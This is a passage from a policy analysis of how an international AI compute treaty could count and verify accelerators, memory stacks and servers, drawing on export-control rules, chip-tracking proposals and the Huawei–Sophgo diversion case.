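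The 1 percent margin would be too large for a treaty. In the worked example, the 6,000 missing stacks are exactly 1 percent of the month's deliveries, so they would not trigger an alarm if inspectors applied the margin after subtracting scrap. A plant that diverted that many every month would supply enough memory for 12,000 H200s in a year.

BIS has since changed the rules around the memory control more than the control itself. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, BIS revised its definition of advanced DRAM soon after the December rule. The definition now includes any die with more than 3,000 vertical channels, and the criteria for cell size and density are stricter. It affects which factories face limits on buying chip-making equipment. The current version of BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* dates from February 2025.

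In January 2026 BIS began to consider licenses for H200 sales to China, which opened a legal route for the memory inside them. IFP estimated that the new policy could permit sales of up to a million chips, nearly all of them H200s. A million H200s would contain about six million memory stacks, which BIS would normally refuse to license for export to China if they were sold separately.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on foreign data centers, does not extend its new control to loose high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to National Law Review, the control covers the rest of the advanced-chip category but omits the HBM entry. The omission makes sense for a rule about computing power, because a loose stack cannot compute. But Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers buy loose stacks through unofficial channels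 at several times the usual price.

### Accelerators without HBM

Counting only HBM would miss every accelerator that doesn't use it. Some designs use GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, or LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones. Others keep data in memory on the logic die, which is extremely fast but takes up so much silicon that little data fits.

How much memory bandwidth matters depends on the task. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a simple model has to read all its weights from memory for each token. If the weights take up 70 GB, an H200, which reads 4.8 terabytes per second, can read them at most about 69 times per second. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, a 2025 card with 96 GB of GDDR7, reads about 1.6 terabytes per second, which limits it to about 23 times. Each pass through the weights can serve many users at once, so the RTX card is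 still useful, but each user gets text more slowly.

Reading a prompt is different because the model processes many tokens in one pass, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Training also processes many tokens together, but it needs memory for intermediate results and fast links between chips, and graphics cards are weak on both.

The table lists products on sale or announced in 2025 and 2026, with their makers' figures.

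| Product | Status | Memory | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | On sale since January 2025 | 32 GB GDDR7 | Gaming, small models |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | Announced September 2025 for late 2026 | 128 GB GDDR7 | Reading long prompts |
| Intel Crescent Island | Announced October 2025, samples planned for late 2026 | 160 GB LPDDR5X | Running models |
| Qualcomm AI200 | Announced October 2025 for 2026 | 768 GB LPDDR per card | Running models |
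| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | Announced March 2026 | About 0.5 GB on the chip | Generating text quickly |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | On sale since 2024 | 44 GB on the chip | Training and running models |

Most of these products are for running models. Nvidia puts 256 Groq 3 chips in a rack to get 128 GB of on-chip memory, and pairs the racks with ordinary accelerators that have HBM. An HBM ledger would therefore record part of the combined system.

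The chip made by Cerebras, an American company, is the clearest exception, because it doesn't use high-bandwidth memory. Each chip takes up nearly a whole wafer, and in training it streams the model's weights from a separate unit that uses ordinary memory. The Emirati company G42 and its partners trained Jais, a family of Arabic and English models, on Cerebras machines. In February 2026 OpenAI began running one of its coding models on Cerebras's WSE-3 chip.

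The chip has neither HBM nor a CoWoS package, so it would also be missing from a packaging ledger limited to CoWoS lines. It would be easy to identify in a foundry ledger, because few other products occupy a whole wafer.

Gaming cards could matter more under a strict treaty. By the US formula, an RTX 5090 has a total processing performance of about 6,700, so 38 of them exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s, and none contains HBM. Poor links between the cards would make them slower than the H100s at most training, but a government that could wait two years might accept that. Memory shortages limit this option for now. IFP cites expectations that Nvidia would cut production of some gaming cards by 30 to 40 percent in 2026 to save memory for AI chips.

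How much these escapes matter depends on where a treaty sets its limit. No developer has announced a leading model trained entirely without HBM, and a treaty that limited only clusters of 100,000 accelerators could probably rely on an HBM count for a few years, though it would still be wise to list Cerebras machines separately. But a few dozen graphics cards could exceed the limits in the MIRI draft. If a treaty also restricted running models, an HBM count would miss more and more of the relevant chips, because companies are designing most new HBM-free products for that purpose.

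### Memory as a second ledger

Scher and colleagues would monitor HBM alongside logic, and neither they nor Koopmanschap and Barten propose starting with memory alone. US export policy treats memory as a separate control point, but BIS asks for a stack count only from exporters who use the license exception.

If inspectors counted both logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a cheater who relied on established suppliers would usually have to evade them in Taiwan and South Korea. China is the most likely exception, because it has its own foundry and now its own HBM maker.

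Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait for an agreement. CXMT's first HBM3E is an early example. Output is small, but it is part of a government-backed effort to escape foreign controls, and Beijing would have to open CXMT's plants to inspectors under the agreement.

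## The case for starting at the server or data center

If a ledger began with finished AI servers, the companies that assemble them or the owners who install them would make the first entries. Inspectors would visit data centers and would not be needed at TSMC, SK Hynix or CXMT. US export controls already depend on knowing where finished chips end up, so this starting point has a longer practical record than the other three, though that record includes some failures.

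### Counting the clusters themselves

A treaty on AI computing power is concerned with large numbers of accelerators working together. A die in a storeroom or an H200 in its box can't train a model until somebody puts it in a server, supplies power and cooling, and connects it to others, so it makes sense to count chips where those things happen. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite, is a precedent. The parties listed their finished capital ships with their tonnage and told each other when they replaced one, but they didn't monitor steel mills.

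Servers are also large, and there are few of them compared with the parts inside. Bare dies fit in a suitcase, but a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg and draws up to 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack weighs more than a tonne. If TSMC's packaging lines made a million large accelerators a month, they would fill 125,000 eight-accelerator servers or about 14,000 racks. Counting servers or racks would also avoid the need to separate out phone chips and defective dies.

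Governments can also hold data center owners responsible. A data center is a fixed building with an operator and an electricity supplier, so a government can require the operator to register its chips and fine it for leaving some out. Starting there would let foundries keep their recipes and defect rates private, and inspectors would not need access to Taiwan's chip plants. Data center owners would have to disclose information instead. They don't like competitors to know how much computing power they have, and some run classified government networks.

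Like an HBM count, this starting point works better under a high limit than a low one. Clusters of 100,000 accelerators occupy a modest number of very large buildings, which inspectors could watch. Under a limit as low as the MIRI draft's 16 H100s, the servers to track are numerous and easy to hide. Two ordinary servers reach that limit, and three, which would exceed it, could fit in one rack in the basement of an office building with a strong enough power supply.

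### Registers of owners

An owner registry works like a land registry. Each accelerator has an entry with its serial number, its owner and usually its location, and the entry is updated when the owner changes. Both buyer and seller should confirm a sale, because otherwise a seller could account for missing chips by naming a buyer who never received them. The registry also has to check who controls the buying company, since a shell company can hide the real owner. It needs separate entries for rented chips, because a customer who runs a model on a rented cluster may not own any hardware.

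Owners have little reason to report a loss, so a registry needs some way to encourage them, such as a refundable deposit. The chip maker would pay, say, 5 percent of the price when it registered a new chip, and the registered owner would get the money back in five yearly payments. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the deposit would be roughly $1,600 a chip. That might persuade an honest but careless company to keep its entries current, though it would hardly deter a smuggler or a government. An unclaimed payment would also give the registry a reason to ask where the chip was.

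Article V of the MIRI draft is the most detailed treaty text on registration. Each country would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a declared facility and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each country would update the register at least every 90 days. The register can include chips made before the treaty, which no production count can do.

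Other rules in the article are meant to let inspectors check the register. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Countries could not spread their chips over so many sites that monitoring became impractical, and the treaty's technical body could order them to consolidate further. That body would also have to approve each transfer of AI chips in advance, and inspectors could watch the move.

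Even with these rules, an owner could file an accurate register, move the chips, train a model and return the chips before the next update 90 days later. By the same arithmetic that gave three days for 4,200 diverted dies, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to finish a banned training run.

To cover the time between updates, Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Governments could begin this immediately, because it needs no new technology, but they would have to give inspectors physical access. Scher and Thiergart allow the first count to come either from owners' declarations, backed by inspections, or from monitoring at the fabrication plants. Cameras at a declared site cannot show chips that never arrived there, and Scher and Thiergart say that the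 scheme depends on preventing chip smuggling in both cases.

The main weakness of relying on owners alone to report deliveries is that an owner can leave a shipment out of the records and keep it out of the building, and the records will still match what inspectors find there. Inspectors need a second figure from somebody who sold or shipped the chips. A ledger would provide one if it began when a server left its assembler, but not if it began at installation.

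### Following an exported server

US officials already have a partial second figure, because sellers need licenses for many exports of advanced chips and report shipments to the government. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses how BIS could use such records to check that chips stay where sellers said they were sending them. It covers only methods that could be ready in about a year.

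| Check on location | How it works | Their rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and delivery records | Low | Forged papers and resales abroad |
| On-site inspection | Count chips and compare serial numbers with those reported to BIS | High | Staff, cost and access |
| Fixed cameras or a guided video tour | Watch the site remotely, or direct staff around it | Medium | Staged or artificial video |
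| Random return | Ask the owner to send in a chip chosen by serial number | High | Needs a registry and places to receive chips |
| Signal timing | Measure how quickly a chip answers a server at a known place | High | Works only on connected chips |

Before any of these, the seller checks the buyer by searching corporate filings and other public records for links to a restricted company. Avellar and Grunewald regard this as a useful screen before export, but it provides no information about where the chips go afterwards. Sellers are also legally required to ask questions when an order looks suspicious, for example when the quantity does not fit the buyer's business.

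Resale makes chips harder to trace through sales records. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but these sell to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. American law also applies to foreign resellers, but enforcing it may require another government's help to get their records.

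Even an inspector looking at the racks may lack a good list to compare them with. BIS has quantities and buyers from license applications and export filings, but those add up shipments over time and do not show what a site holds now. Its general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log, though data centers with Data Center Validated End User status, a special BIS authorization, must keep one and report twice a year. Without a list, inspectors can still notice a building that is plainly too small for the chips shipped to it, which is a good reason to investigate but does not account for the chips.

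Random return requests would avoid some of these problems. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. By Baker's sampling formula, if 1 percent of 100,000 registered chips had gone missing, 230 requests would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them.

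The burden on owners would be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year because of faults. At that rate, the owners of 100,000 chips already replace about 450 a year, roughly twice the number of requests in the example. BIS could lend owners spares while their chips are being inspected. But embassy staff would need secure storage and training in identifying chips, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting only in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. An international treaty would need other depots, because rival governments do not trust US embassies.

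BIS has little capacity for this work. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the money would fully close the gap. They would rely on sellers and independent auditors, though the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

### Location by signal time

Signal timing could provide a continuous, low-cost check of a chip's location. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which shows that the reply came from that chip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip.

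If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 400 km away, which is consistent with a data center in Singapore or southern Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer from there through fiber would take at least 20 milliseconds.

A slow answer shows much less, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. A chip in Malaysia might take 30 milliseconds to answer because of poor routing. The test can therefore clear a chip that answers quickly, but a slow one needs a closer landmark or a visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks around countries with a high risk of diversion. The location estimate is also only as precise as the timing, and an estimate accurate to a few hundred kilometers can't distinguish a declared data center from an undeclared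 one in the same city.

They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. At about $31,000 for an H100, the higher figure would buy about 400 chips. They also report that researchers have tested a rudimentary version on H100s.

The method relies on the secret key, the network and the landmarks. Scher and Thiergart consider the key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer from an approved place. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this check. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a cheater could also manipulate the network delay or take control of a landmark. These attacks take more skill than forging a customs form, so timing could be a strong check on ordinary smugglers but a weaker one on a government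 with a national laboratory.

### Chips that never reach the register

Timing works only when a chip has power and a network connection. An accelerator in a warehouse or on a ship can't respond to a landmark, so none of the finished H200s in Nvidia's inventory would have responded. Neither would a working cluster whose owner kept it off outside networks, as many owners of sensitive systems do. A missing response is informative only if the inspector has a list of the chips that should respond, and a ledger that starts at the data center has no entry for a chip until somebody installs it.

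If counting starts at the server, the largest loophole is that makers can sell accelerators separately and buyers can put them into undeclared servers. Many firms assemble servers, and the work requires nothing like the conversion plant that Iraq had to hide. By the test in paragraph 34(c), an accelerator is already usable for its next step, so full accounting would begin at packaging or earlier.

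The MIRI draft lets stocks below 16 H100-equivalents remain outside declared facilities, provided that nobody combines them or moves them between sites to avoid monitoring. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch for sales that build up into a larger cluster. The draft can allow this because Article VI records chips from the foundry onward. If the ledger began at the data center, the same exemption would leave nobody with a list of the small buyers.

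The third gap is between the assembler and the declared site, where the two best-known recent cases arose. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. US rules do not allow Blackwell sales to China. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. A register of Chinese data centers would have listed the servers only if their owner had declared them.

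In the other case, federal prosecutors in New York indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, in 2026 for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, equipment had already gone to China when inspectors visited the site where it should have been. If these allegations, which prosecutors still have to prove, are true, they show a weakness in a ledger that starts with the server, because the assembler would make the first entry and people inside the company could falsify it.

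Starting the count earlier would not have prevented either shipment. In both cases, recorded servers were sold through ordinary channels and then diverted, with false information about where they went. A packaging ledger would have given investigators a list of serial numbers from a source other than the server maker to compare with what they found in Shanghai or at the inspected site, but someone would still have had to go there and look. The two cases also can't be used to estimate how many chips are smuggled, because only traced shipments became public.

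### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have responded to diversion with the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location check for exported advanced AI chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users.

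The bill is less specific about technology than its supporters sometimes suggest, calling for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible mechanisms: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips. If the Commerce Department chose company statements, it would add little to the existing paper trail, but choosing chip signals would create the first large test of remote location checks.

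The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the act in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the final text. Eastland's sources said the negotiators had made minimal changes to it and to two related bills. The defense bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

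On November 30, 2026, before Congress had finished legislating, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Nvidia says the service "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It covers more than 100,000 data center chips, about three days' output if the industry makes a million large accelerators a month. Nvidia also said it would continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery.

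Nvidia first described the service in 2025 as optional software that customers would install to monitor power use, temperature and faults. The company said that the software could not change a chip's settings and that its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. By May 2026, Nvidia had made the service generally available and added an identity check. Each chip signs a report on its firmware and configuration, and an Nvidia server compares the report with the expected values, daily or on request.

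This check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. It shows that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but not where it is. The May description groups machines by the site where the owner enrolled them. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing a timing check that uses its own servers as landmarks, reportedly for Blackwell first. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for providers that don't comply.

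### The dispute over tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, has since disputed this, telling MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

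Nvidia's November announcement is better evidence than a private remark, because a company would not impose a tool on its customers if it thought the tool could not work. But Nvidia has shown only that it can get newer chips in connected data centers to report their identity, which is less than supporters claim. No one has shown that a location check works against an owner who wants to defeat it, so the association was right that the method is untested in that sense.

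Sellers worry about delay. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia. He says that honest customers who had already passed screening now face another layer of compliance. He is complaining about the November rule that requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but the complaint would apply to mandatory tracking too. He would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Supporters of the bill can reply that tracking could allow sales that a government might otherwise restrict for a whole region.

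Another objection is that smugglers will leave the software off. Avellar and Grunewald answer that a check can be worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined cheat can get past it. They would combine several methods, timing signals continuously and inspecting whenever something looks wrong. Making evasion more expensive is a reasonable standard for export controls, which aim to slow China's purchases. A treaty that limits clusters to 16 H100s needs a much lower failure rate, because a single diverted shipment could break it.

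Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export enforcement could serve as a trial for the checks a future AI agreement would need. The technical lessons would carry over, but an agreement would need different institutions. Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence, which supports only its own data center hardware, and the audits are for BIS. China is unlikely to accept location reports from an American company's servers, and the United States is just as unlikely to accept them from Huawei. An international body would have to run its own landmarks in both countries, and chip makers would have to give it a way to check each chip's signature.

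## Can dies and memory taken before the count become accelerators elsewhere?

If counting starts late in the supply chain, the dies and memory made before that point go uncounted. This matters little if only inspected plants can join logic dies to memory, but if a government can do so in its own plants, any uncounted die could become an accelerator. In a similar case, Huawei built many of its recent Ascend accelerators from Taiwanese logic dies and South Korean memory, although American export controls barred it from buying the dies.

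### Dies ordered in another company's name

The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC had made Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip before then, and early reports credited SMIC, China's leading foundry, with the next version, the 910B. In late 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a 910B and found a die from TSMC. The die reportedly matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

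The evidence that TSMC's dies reached Huawei is strong. A firm with no stake in the result found them in a physical examination, and an unnamed Taiwanese official later told the New York Times that the chips had "ended up in the hands of Huawei". According to Notebookcheck, a teardown of the next model, the Ascend 910C, found TSMC dies again, this time beside memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

The number of dies is less certain. Government officials told CSIS that there were more than 2 million, according to its March 2025 report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. IFP's *The H20 Problem* also gives more than 2 million, possibly from the same officials. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure of more than 2.9 million. Lennart Heim, an analyst of AI hardware, estimates about 3 million,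 according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

A rough check supports the higher figures. Patel has said that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. Trade estimates put a wafer on TSMC's 7-nanometer process at around $10,000, so that would buy about 50,000 wafers. CSIS calculates that 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, which gives 4 million dies, good and bad. If 2.9 million of them worked, the yield was a little over 70 percent, which is believable for a mature process. But the $500 million and the 2.9 million both come from Patel, so the check shows only that the two figures are consistent with each other.

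The US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist, according to Tweakers' Dutch summary of Reuters reporting. BIS then issued the foundry rule. It also investigated TSMC, and in April 2025 sources told Reuters that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That figure fits BIS's treatment of Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, which agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252.5 million. This was twice the value of the equipment it had illegally sent to SMIC, which was about $126 million according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The same ratio applied to the price of Sophgo's wafers would give $1 billion. BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty against TSMC by late 2026.

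Meanwhile, members of Congress from both parties worried that this could happen again. In July 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter from Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, to the head of BIS. Warren argued that the decision not to enforce a companion licensing rule had restored the conditions Huawei exploited, and asked for the quarterly reports foundries had filed. In August the House Select Committee on China asked BIS whether it had uncovered any further diversion.

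Under the November 2026 rule, a foundry can no longer rely on the specifications that a customer supplies, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). TSMC reportedly held back shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked them. TSMC has not confirmed the pause, and *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) traces the report to a single outlet, Nikkei Asia.

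### What each ledger would have recorded

Each starting point can be applied to the Sophgo order, assuming Huawei and Sophgo would have behaved the same way.

| Starting point | When the dies would have entered the ledger | What would have looked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | When TSMC finished them, with Sophgo as the customer | Sophgo could not show the dies, or accelerators containing them |
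| High-bandwidth memory | Never, though the memory would have | Millions of stacks in China, with too few declared accelerators to hold them |
| Packaging, with inspectors only outside China | Never | Nothing |
| Packaging, with inspectors in China too | When they reached a declared packaging line | Nothing in the count, though nobody could trace the dies |
| Server or data center | When an owner declared an Ascend server | Nothing, unless somebody opened a chip |

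A foundry ledger would have shown the correct number of dies but the wrong holder. In the earlier example of a false defect rate, the foundry was cheating. Here, as far as anyone has shown, TSMC was deceived about its customer, and its production records were probably accurate. A treaty body that copied those records and accepted the customer's name would have listed about 2.9 million dies under Sophgo without detecting a problem.

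Inspectors would have discovered the diversion only when they asked Sophgo to account for the dies. Sophgo would have had to show them the dies, accelerators made from them, or evidence that someone had witnessed their destruction. Since the dies had gone to Huawei, nearly all of them would have been missing, and a single visit would probably have been enough to detect this without a sampling formula.

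Inspectors might have become suspicious without a visit, by comparing the foundry's ledger with a register of installed chips. Each die measured 666 square millimeters, about four-fifths of the area of an H100's die. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million accelerators in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a company with 2.9 million large AI dies should have been one of the biggest accelerator sellers in the world, with its chips common in data centers. The register would have shown almost none of its chips.

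TSMC might also have caught the order by checking the design file, because Sophgo's die closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had manufactured a few years earlier. Comparing the layouts would not have required estimating the chip's speed or guessing its purpose. However, a more careful buyer could have rearranged the circuits, and the contracts that stop foundries from analyzing customers' files would still have been an obstacle.

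Counting at packaging gives a more mixed result. If the treaty had covered packaging plants in China and Huawei had used only declared ones, inspectors would have counted every finished Ascend. That would be enough for a treaty that limits accelerators regardless of where their parts came from, and the false customer wouldn't matter. But if Huawei had used a hidden packaging line, inspectors would have had no record of those chips and no missing dies to prompt a search.

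In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei was still obtaining network switch chips and data-center processors from TSMC through shell companies, including some made on the more advanced 5-nanometer process. They offer less evidence for this than for the Ascend dies. If they are right, a ledger limited to accelerator dies would have missed these chips. The chips also help an AI program, because SMIC can make more Ascends with the capacity it would otherwise have used for them.

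### Memory bought before the ban

Huawei also needed memory, and most of it arrived legally. BIS announced its control on HBM on December 2, 2024, about four weeks before exporters had to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those weeks. They put Samsung's total direct sales to China at 11.4 million stacks, and China's whole stock, including HBM from other suppliers and routes, at 13 million.

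Buyers had plenty of warning of the control. According to CSIS, Bloomberg reported the plan in August 2024, while IFP dates the leak to nearly six months before the rule. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stored enough HBM for at least a year of its planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. SemiAnalysis says Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to get its memory into the leading Western accelerators.

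The 13 million figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate, and Epoch AI's model starts from it, so the two are not independent estimates. CSIS's sources gave a separate, less precise account, but it also describes a stock large enough to support about a year's output. According to the SemiWiki post, South Korean memory makers have said that they comply with American export rules and no longer supply Huawei. Both claims could be true even if they made very large sales before the deadline.

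If a ledger starting at the memory maker had existed in 2024, it would have recorded all these stacks. It would have been useful in the months before the ban, because a jump in shipments to one country is obvious in production records and hard to see anywhere else. Treaty talks would give buyers far longer than a few months to stock up.

### Memory that arrived inside other packages

Some HBM allegedly also reached China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues say two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied non-functional chips containing HBM that buyers in China could recover. They say they told the US government privately in January 2025 and published the allegation later. They believe the trade has since stopped, because the companies' revenue returned to normal, but they do not rule out other routes. They include no response from either company.

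Much of the public evidence is financial. CoAsia and Faraday publish their revenue every month, and analysts attribute sharp rises in it to restricted memory. To estimate the quantity, Epoch AI treated all revenue above the usual level as smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte and assumed that 80 percent went to Huawei. This gave enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025. Revenue can rise for ordinary reasons, such as a large new customer or higher prices, and Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative". Epoch AI also assumes that smuggling continued in 2026, whereas Patel and colleagues thought this scheme was over. The allegation is plausible and specific, but much less certain than the finding about TSMC's dies.

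If the allegation is true, the American practice of judging a package by its processing performance would miss this memory, because a device that barely works, or doesn't work at all, has little or no performance. Two of the ledgers could miss it as well. A packaging ledger would leave out these packages if it listed only devices that had passed the final test. A memory ledger would include the stacks at first, but would lose them if it closed their entries once they went into a shipped package.

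This gap would close if each HBM stack stayed on the ledger until it was destroyed or its accelerator reached a declared facility. The rule would have to cover any package containing HBM, whatever its processing performance.

### How many accelerators the parts allowed

The Ascend 910B uses one logic die and four of the stockpiled memory stacks. The 910C joins two of the same dies and eight stacks in one package. Someone had to package these chips outside the plants approved under American rules, and China has companies that could. Epoch AI describes packaging as a relative strength of Chinese industry and names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades.

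The work succeeded, though less efficiently than at TSMC. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, and Epoch AI assumes 80 percent. The table shows what each stock could support if Huawei had used all of it for 910Cs and lost a quarter of them in packaging.

| Stock | Amount | Needed per 910C | 910Cs it could start | 910Cs that would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
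| TSMC dies, officials' estimate | 2.0 million | 2 | 1.0 million | 750,000 |
| TSMC dies, SemiAnalysis's estimate | 2.9 million | 2 | 1.45 million | about 1.1 million |
| HBM, all of China's stock | 13 million | 8 | about 1.6 million | about 1.2 million |
| HBM, if Huawei had 80 percent of it | 10.4 million | 8 | 1.3 million | about 980,000 |

By SemiAnalysis's figures, the stocks of dies and memory nearly matched. Which would have run out first depends on how much HBM went to Huawei's competitors. The officials' lower figure for dies would make dies the scarcer part. But Huawei was also getting dies from SMIC and had no comparable source of new memory, so in practice memory became the limit.

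Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million memory stacks left at the start of 2026, out of a supply of 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei produced roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contained about 6.1 million stacks. At an 80 percent packaging yield, making them would have used about 7.6 million. The remaining stacks are enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs and, at the same yield, finish 280,000.

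The remainder is sensitive to the assumptions. With CSIS's 75 percent yield, it falls to about 215,000 accelerators. If Huawei had 90 percent of the memory instead of 80, it rises to about 410,000. Epoch AI adds the 150,000 accelerators that the allegedly smuggled memory would have saved for later use, which brings its total to 430,000 910Cs for 2026.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year and its TSMC dies by about June 2026. Epoch AI's later analysis estimated that the memory would run out during 2026. No public record gives the actual dates. By either estimate, parts that Huawei collected mostly in 2024 supplied its production for more than a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo and BIS closed the legal route for memory.

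Total output is also disputed. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and they reject a reported figure of 200,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025. Wccftech reports that the Japanese bank Mizuho estimates more than 700,000. The 200,000 figure may have been meant to count only chips that China could make without foreign dies, which would explain part of the difference.

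Estimates of SMIC's yield vary just as much. In early 2025 CSIS's sources put it at 20 percent for the Ascend die, the Financial Times at about 40 percent, and Mizuho later at about 30 percent. The lower the yield, the fewer of Huawei's accelerators could have had Chinese dies. At 20 percent, SMIC would have got 16 good dies from each wafer and needed about 180,000 wafers to match TSMC's 2.9 million dies. CSIS put SMIC's entire 7-nanometer output at 20,000 wafers a month, so this would have taken about nine months and left no wafers for phone chips.

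By Epoch AI's figures, the stockpiled memory was enough for about 300,000 910Bs and 890,000 910Cs, including those still to be made in 2026. A 910C reportedly performs 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about 81 percent of an H100, and a 910B has half as many dies. Together, these accelerators are equivalent to roughly 840,000 H100s by specification, but they are worth less in practice. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found in tests that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running models and is unattractive for training them.

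Far smaller quantities matter under a strict treaty. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 16 H100s, and twenty 910Cs have more total processing performance than that. At a 75 percent packaging yield, a government would need 54 dies and 216 memory stacks to build them.

### Is a bare die harmless without memory?

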